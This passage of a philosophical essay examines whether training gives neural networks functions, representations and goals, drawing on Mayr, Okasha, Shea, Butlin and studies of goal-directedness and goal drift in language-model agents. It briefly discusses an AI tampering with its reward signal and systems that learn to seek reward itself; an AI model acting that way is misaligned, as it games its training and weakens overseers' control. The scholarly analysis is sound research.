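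By the end of training, these heads are no longer for matching the new character to an example. It is still correct to say that they are for copying a label, but this description leaves out the difference between the two methods. A claim about what a part of a network is for therefore has to specify a time and a level of detail.

### Not every ability has its own history

In *How etiology does, and how it should, shape modeling choices in neuroscience*, the philosopher Elber-Dorozko discusses the choice of level in comparisons between trained networks and brains. In one well-known study, Daniel Yamins and colleagues trained a network to classify objects in photographs. The network's activity predicted about half the variation in the responses of neurons in a visual area of monkeys' brains, although they hadn't trained it on brain data. They suggested that the two were similar because evolution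 and development had selected the brain area for similar tasks.

Elber-Dorozko warns that a brain can do many things that no separate process optimised it to do. Some are side effects. A scientist who had never seen a light bulb might notice its heat and build a radiator to explain it. Both get hot when plugged in, but the radiator is a bad model because the bulb's heat comes from how it makes light. Other abilities are only parts of a broader one. Telling zebras from tigers surely helped our ancestors survive, but it didn't evolve separately from the rest of their vision. A network trained only on zebras and tigers might instead call anything black and white a zebra.

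*Can neuroscientists ask the wrong questions?*, an earlier version of the argument, asks whether the brain came to have an ability "because of its own effects", a phrase very close to Wright's formula. But Elber-Dorozko doesn't use a system's history to define what it computes. Two systems with different histories can work the same way, and history is one kind of evidence about how they work.

One objection is that a hard task may have so few solutions that any two systems that master it are likely to work alike, whatever their histories. Rosa Cao and Yamins had already suggested this in 2022. They may be right about some tasks, but Elber-Dorozko points out that the computer Deep Blue played chess very differently from a human champion.

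Removing an induction head may make a model worse at repeating surnames, but it doesn't follow that the head is *for* repeating surnames, because pretraining lowers a single loss over all kinds of text. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording showed how absurd such conclusions can be by applying neuroscience methods to a microprocessor that ran three video games. Disabling certain transistors stopped only Donkey Kong, although no engineer had designed those transistors specifically for that game.

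We could repeat the experiment by Şahin and colleagues but leave only repeated surnames out of the loss. If the usual heads still formed and still copied surnames, "continuing repeated sequences" would describe their function better than "copying surnames". If they formed but no longer copied surnames, the benefit of copying surnames would have mattered separately.

### From functions to representations

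The distinction between present role and history also matters for what a network's internal states represent. Suppose researchers train a simple program, called a probe, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a noun should be singular or plural. If the probe succeeds, the activity carries this information, but the model may not use it. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how to check. After "I ate these", a model should assign a higher probability to "apples" than to "apple". If changing the activity from plural to singular reverses that order, the model uses the information. Neither the probe nor the change shows how the model came to have such a state.

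On some theories, we need to know what a part of a network is for before we can say what its states represent. Nicholas Shea argues in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that a state represents a condition if its relation to that condition helps explain how the system achieves outcomes that some process, such as learning from feedback, has stabilised. What a state represents can therefore depend on learning within a single lifetime as well as on evolution.

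If training counts as feedback, this account fits the induction head well. The record for "Pell" in the list represents that "Zorvik" came before "Pell", because this relation explains how the network succeeds in continuing repeated sequences, and training stabilised that success. If a researcher changes the record to name a different word, the record becomes false.

One objection is that the history seems to add nothing to the explanation of how the network works. A chance duplicate with the same weights would use the same record in the same way, and changing that record would alter the next word just as much. A defender of Shea could reply that the history explains why continuing the sequence counts as success rather than just something the network does. This is reasonable, but it means we need the history to say when the network is wrong, not to predict what it will write.

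Coelho Mollo and Millière also rely on history when they ask whether language models can refer to the world. They require an internal state to carry information about the world and to have been selected for carrying it. They cite training on human ratings as a source of this selection.

But raters judge whole answers, so even if the model acquires the function of stating facts, a particular state inside it may not share that function. The state may have formed during pretraining because it helped predict text, and the later training may have changed only how the model uses it. To test this, researchers could compare checkpoints from before and after training on the ratings, and train another copy with the same ratings shuffled among the answers. If the state became more accurate only in the model trained on the real ratings, that would be good evidence that training had selected it for tracking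 the facts, or at least what the raters took to be the facts.

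## Does a function acquired in training make a system goal-directed?

A heart has the function of pumping blood, but it doesn't pursue anything. Its rate changes when we run upstairs, but that adjustment belongs to the body's system for regulating circulation, of which the heart is one part. If a clot blocks an artery, the heart doesn't look for another route. A homing missile, by contrast, pursues an aircraft. It detects the heat of the engine, turns when the aircraft turns, and can hit it from many starting positions. The missile is goal-directed because it adjusts its behaviour to reach an outcome across varied circumstances.

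If training creates functions, part of a network can have a function in the way a heart does, but that doesn't imply that the network pursues anything.

### Mayr's categories

Ernst Mayr thought that philosophers had gone wrong by treating everything called "teleological" as one phenomenon. He proposed a division in *Teleological and teleonomic, a new analysis* (1974) and revised it in *The Idea of Teleology* (1992), which has four categories:

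- Teleomatic processes reach an end state by physical law alone. A dropped stone hits the ground, and hot iron cools.
- Teleonomic processes owe their goal-directedness to a program. Examples are a bird's migration and the development of an embryo.
- Adapted features, such as hearts and eyes, serve a function as a result of selection but pursue nothing themselves.
- Cosmic teleology is the supposed tendency of the whole world towards perfection. Mayr held that there is no such thing.

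In an interview for Web of Stories, an archive of recorded life stories, he added purposive activities. He said he had long ignored them because he thought they were strictly human, but research on animal behaviour changed his mind. His example was a pride of lionesses that splits up so that some attack the prey while others cut off its escape.

Mayr used "program" to mean coded information that controls a process and leads it towards a goal. The program exists before the process starts, so the future doesn't have to cause anything in the present. A "closed" program has all its instructions in the genes, while an "open" one also takes in information during the animal's life. For example, a gosling hatches ready to follow a parent but learns from experience what to follow.

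### Is a thermostat goal-directed?

Critics found the idea of a program vague. Eve-Marie Engels argued that if we can predict that a stone will fall, we may as well call it programmed to fall. Mayr replied that she would then have to say that a stone that falls from a mountain and kills someone was programmed to kill. His better answer was that every piece of uranium decays by the same laws, whereas programs are specific and often unique.

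*Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha 2022) describes Ernest Nagel's objection that the knee jerk is programmed but has no goal. Mayr accepted that some reflexes are teleonomic, such as blinking when something approaches the eye, but he thought the knee jerk was an irrelevant property of certain nerves. But then we seem to be deciding which reflexes have goals before we know anything about their programs.

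A thermostat is a harder case for Mayr. Its setting exists before the heating comes on and controls what follows, so it seems to fit his definition. He wanted to exclude it, and by 1992 he regarded artifacts as "only analogs" of teleonomic systems. Yet in the same article he holds that a program's origin is irrelevant to its definition, and that the programs of computers and organisms are strictly equivalent. In an earlier passage, reproduced on the email list Darwin-L (1993), he says that an individual's genetically based action is no more and no less purposive than that of a programmed computer. It seems more consistent to count the thermostat and the missile as goal-directed in a minimal sense, and then to ask what other systems can do beyond that.

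Nagel looked for goals in behaviour. On his view, a goal-directed system can reach the same end by different routes and corrects for disturbances. Okasha thinks behaviour alone can't settle what the goal is. A salmon may be heading for the stream where it hatched even if the stream has dried up and there is nothing at the end of the journey for it to respond to.

Okasha also thinks that "program" is at best a metaphor for a genome, because gene activity often depends on the environment. He prefers to ask whether a system has an inner state, not necessarily conscious, that represents the end point and helps to produce the behaviour. He is unsure whether this criterion would cover a tadpole's growth into a frog. He suggests that we may class such different processes together only because they all remind us of someone acting on purpose.

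A behaviour's goal can also differ from its function. Some plankton move up and down during the day in response to light. Wright took their goal to be constant light and the function of their movement to be a constant supply of oxygen. Okasha points out that the benefit is more likely to be something linked to the light level, such as avoiding predators, but he agrees that goal and function can differ. Under an experimenter's lamp, the plankton would presumably follow the light even if that brought them closer to a predator.

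### How far ahead a system looks

Some researchers grade systems by how far ahead their internal models reach. A thermostat responds to the present temperature, whereas a person filling a kettle is thinking of the tea she will drink in five minutes. These researchers start from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which describes living things as acting and learning to avoid surprising observations. The surprise of an observation o under a model m is −log P(o | m), which is larger for less probable observations and has the same form as the loss in next-word prediction. Free energy is never lower than surprise, so a system that keeps its free energy low also limits its surprise.

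A more advanced system has a model that includes its own possible actions. It compares them by their expected free energy, which is the expected cost minus the expected gain in information. For example, someone whose tea may be too hot can gulp it or take a small sip. Gulping could scald her tongue, while sipping carries little risk and lets her find out the temperature. Natural selection ranks low on this scale, however well its products work, because it depends on which organisms survive now and doesn't compare possible futures.

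The scale is useful for comparing systems that plan, but less useful for deciding whether a system has a goal. A missile that reacts only to the current position of a heat source still pursues the aircraft. The mathematics of free energy can also describe a cooling cup of tea, so fitting such a description doesn't show that a system contains a model of anything.

### Four artificial systems

Training a network, like the operation of a thermostat, is an artificial process that follows instructions towards an end someone chose. A program calculates each change to the weights, and people wrote that program to lower the loss. Engineers often compare training to a ball rolling downhill, which would make it a teleomatic process, but no physical law pushes the weights towards a lower loss. Because the training program adjusts the network, the falling loss doesn't show that the network itself is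 trying to lower it, in the same way that a thermostat keeping a room at 20 degrees doesn't show that the room is pursuing that temperature.

A trained image classifier with fixed weights is more like the heart. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) discusses AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts images into 1,000 categories. Training tended to preserve weights that turned the internal pattern typical of pandas into the label "panda", so producing that label can be their function. But if AlexNet's answer is wrong, it doesn't process the image again or try another method. The classifier comes closest to an adapted feature, if we extend that category from organisms to artifacts.

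A chess program that searches ahead is goal-directed. It searches possible sequences of moves by both sides, scores the resulting positions and plays the move that leads to the best one. It meets Nagel's standard because it can reach the same end by different routes, for example by finding another attack when the opponent blocks the first. It meets Okasha's because its representation of a winning position helps to determine its moves. Whether it is also purposive in Mayr's sense depends on whether that representation counts as mental.

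A language-model agent that uses tools is harder to classify. Engineers run the model in a loop in which it writes a command, another program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model writes its next command. Suppose a user asks such an agent to fix a software bug. The first repair fails a test, and the agent reads the error message and changes a different file. It is adjusting its behaviour to reach an outcome, so it is goal-directed with respect to this task.

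But the goal comes from the prompt, and the next user may set the opposite one. Training has supplied something like an open program. The model is ready to work on whatever task the prompt describes, much as a gosling is ready to follow whatever it learns from experience to treat as its parent. So the agent's goal at a given moment differs from any function its parts acquired in training.

An agent may also look more goal-directed than it is. Portia spiders take detours to reach their prey, even when this means losing sight of it, and they seem to plan the route. But Okasha describes experiments showing that they follow a rule of thumb based on the horizontal lines in their field of view. Similarly, an agent might run the tests after every change only because programmers in its training text did.

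### Learning to act for later rewards

So far we have judged systems by what they do now. Butlin thinks their history matters too. He argues that reinforcement learning produces agents, meaning systems with goals, and that supervised learning does not. In supervised learning, the feedback specifies the correct output for each input, as the labels did for AlexNet. On his view, an agent must have learned to produce its outputs because of what they contribute to reward over a series of interactions.

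Imagine a game with two doors. The left door gives 2 points and ends the game. The right door gives nothing, but it leads to a room with a box, and opening the box gives 10 points and ends the game. A method called Q-learning stores an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward that will follow if the system takes action a in situation s. After each action, it calculates an error:

R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

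R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the estimate for the best action in the next situation, and γ reduces the value of later rewards. The system then adds a fraction of this error to the old estimate.

Suppose γ is 0.9, the fraction is one half, and all the estimates start at 0. The first time the system goes through the right door, its estimate for that door stays at 0, but its estimate for opening the box rises to 5. The second time, the error for the door is 0.9 × 5, or 4.5, so the estimate for the door rises to 2.25. This is already more than the system can ever get by going through the left door. The system comes to prefer the right door because it leads to the box.

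AlexNet couldn't learn anything like this, because its answers don't affect which image comes next and its training compares each answer only with the correct label. Learning from reward isn't always enough. A system that chooses among slot machines may learn which one pays best, but its choices don't change the situation it faces next, so Butlin doesn't generally count such a system as an agent.

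He also excludes programs that plan with a model supplied by their programmers, because they haven't learned anything. This would exclude a chess program with hand-written rules and scoring, even if it beat every human player. That result is odd if the question is whether the program is pursuing a win, but it makes more sense if the question is which systems have acquired goals of their own.

Butlin's view has a similar consequence for mimics. Suppose engineers train a second network to copy the recorded choices of a system that learned the two-door game. The second network also takes the right door, but Butlin denies that it is an agent, because its own training was not sensitive to what lay behind the door. The original system remains an agent even after engineers freeze its weights, since its choices still result from the right kind of learning.

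### Models trained in both ways

Chatbots usually go through both pretraining and reinforcement learning. In pretraining, a language model's predictions don't change what it reads next. Butlin therefore denies that models with only this training are agents. He mentions that some go on to reinforcement learning, but doesn't say whether this makes them agents.

On Butlin's account, the answer depends on what we count as one output. Suppose a model receives a prompt, writes a response and gets a single reward. If the whole response is the output, the model is in much the same position as the system at the slot machines, because its response doesn't affect the next prompt. If each word is an output, the model's situation changes with every word, since it reads what it has already written. The REINFORCE update makes the early words of a well-rewarded response more probable because of how the response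 turned out, so a model can learn to start with a calculation because this leads to a correct answer. Butlin accepts Monte Carlo control as sufficient for agency, and that method also learns from the total reward that followed each action.

Counting by words seems better, because the model produces them one at a time. But pretraining explains much of what it writes. Without reinforcement learning, the model might still have written a common phrase in the same place, though it might not have acquired the habit of calculating first. Butlin holds that systems become agents gradually, as learning of the right kind explains more of their outputs, so a model trained by both pretraining and reinforcement learning can be an agent to some degree. The case for agency is stronger when reinforcement learning involves tools, because the model's commands then determine which results it reads next.

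### Is reward what the system seeks?

Even if reinforcement learning gives a system goals, reward need not be one of them. The AI researcher Alex Turner argued this in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In REINFORCE and the methods he discusses, reward strengthens whatever led to the rewarded output, whether or not the system represents or wants the reward. If a robot is rewarded for putting litter in a bin, training strengthens its tendencies to notice litter, pick it up and drop it in the bin. Training strengthens a tendency to tamper with the reward signal only if the robot has tampered with it and gained reward by doing so.

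Turner is right about the update rule, and his thesis fits the CoinRun agents, which ran to the right although they were rewarded only for reaching the coin. Similarly, avoiding predators may explain why the plankton's movement evolved, but the plankton respond to light.

Even if all this is true, we can still expect some systems to seek reward, like the fitness-seekers in the behavioural selection model. A system that worked out what its trainers would reward in each new task would do well even where a narrower aim, such as tidying, did badly, so training would tend to strengthen its interest in reward. This argument is good, but it applies only to systems that reason this way during training, and only where the narrower aim earns less reward.

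Some systems also use estimates of reward when they choose what to do. Butlin describes R-Max, a method that keeps one table of where each action is likely to lead and another of how much reward to expect in each situation. It looks a fixed number of steps ahead and picks the action that begins the sequence with the highest expected reward. Such a system can be said to seek reward, though strictly it seeks whatever its table lists as rewarding. If engineers emptied a box that had held a reward, and the table still listed it as rewarding, the system would still head for the box.

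### Spoiling the reward

Psychologists can test whether an animal acts for the sake of an outcome by making the outcome unappealing. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson did this in 1981 with rats that had learned to press a lever for food pellets. While the lever was out of reach, they gave some of the rats pellets followed by a drug that made the rats ill. When the rats could reach the lever again, these rats pressed it less than rats for which the pellets had not been paired with illness.

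No pellets arrived during the test. If they had, the rats might have pressed less only because each press brought something unpleasant. To press less from the start, the rats had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are bad.

Adams reported in 1982 that spoiling the food reduced lever pressing in rats that had earned 100 pellets, but not in rats that had earned 500. Pressing had the same kind of reinforcement history in both groups, so on a selected-effects theory that includes learning, its function in both was to get food. But only the rats with less training still pressed for the sake of the food, while the others pressed from habit.

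Dickinson also requires an animal's behaviour to depend on whether the action still causes the outcome. If a different action starts to bring food, the animal should be able to learn this. Okasha thinks this is too strict, because an animal could act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to learn which actions cause which outcomes.

The two-door game shows how habits can arise in machines. Suppose a trained Q-learning system and a trained R-Max system both learn, without going near the doors, that opening the box now loses 10 points. The Q-learning system lowers its estimate for the box, but its estimate for the right door stays high until it goes through that door again. R-Max changes one entry in its table of rewards, recalculates and takes the left door. Butlin counts both as agents, and says that his account of goals isn't meant to separate goal-directed behaviour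 from habit.

An equivalent test for a language model could go like this:

1. Train a model to answer questions by fetching records from archive A or archive B, and reward correct answers. Make A's records more accurate, so that the model comes to prefer them.
2. Fix the weights. Give one copy of the model a news report that someone has falsified A's records, and give another copy the same report about B. The report shouldn't mention fetching or tell the model what to do.
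3. Ask each copy which records are reliable, to check that it has taken in the news.
4. Set new questions, but return a "please wait" message whenever the model requests a record. Count how often each copy tries archive A first.

The "please wait" message serves the same purpose as the missing pellets, since it prevents the model from discovering from the records that they are bad. If the model requests A less often only when A is the falsified archive, its requests depend on the value of the records. If it says that A is unreliable but keeps requesting A's records just as often, it is behaving like the rats with long training. Repeating the test on copies of the model saved at different stages of training would show whether further reinforcement turns the choice into a habit.

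The news report must not contain instructions, because a model that obeyed "don't use archive A" might only be following an instruction. Even without one, a model trained on many stories in which people stop using falsified records might copy that behavior. Invented archives with an unfamiliar kind of fault would make this less likely.

### Measurements on language models

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), Tom Everitt and colleagues measured how fully models use their abilities to pursue a goal that a prompt gives them. A model may fail at a task because it can't do it or because it doesn't apply abilities that it has. To distinguish these, the researchers tested the parts of a task separately. In a simulated world of blocks, for example, a model might have to measure the blocks, work out which ones to use and carry out a plan for stacking them. From its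 performance on the parts, they estimated how well it could do on the whole, and compared this with how well it did. The idea can be put as a ratio:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result its abilities allow − random result)

Suppose random stacking produces a tower 20 cm high, and a model that is able to build a 40 cm tower builds one of 35 cm. Its score is (35 − 20)/(40 − 20), or 0.75. A weaker model that was able to build only a 30 cm tower, and built one that high, would score 1.

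Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and found that most were not fully goal-directed in this sense. A model's goal-directedness was fairly consistent across tasks and differed from its performance. Prompts meant to motivate the models had only a moderate effect.

Separating effort from ability improves on counting successes. But the method assumes that abilities shown on short tasks are still available in a long one. A model that measures blocks accurately on their own may lose track of the measurements once it also has to plan and build. It would then get a low score because it lacked an ability the short tasks didn't test.

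To test persistence, Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal in the system prompt and then exposed them to competing objectives during long runs (*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, 2025). The best agent, which used Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024), kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but all the models drifted to some extent. Drift correlated with a growing tendency to continue patterns in the text as it got longer, which suggests that an agent may sometimes repeat its earlier choices instead of working out what the goal now requires.

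In both studies the experimenters set the goal, so a high score shows that a model can pursue an assigned goal but not that training gave it one of its own. To look for such a goal, researchers would have to vary the assigned task and check whether the model kept pursuing the same outcome when no prompt asked for it.
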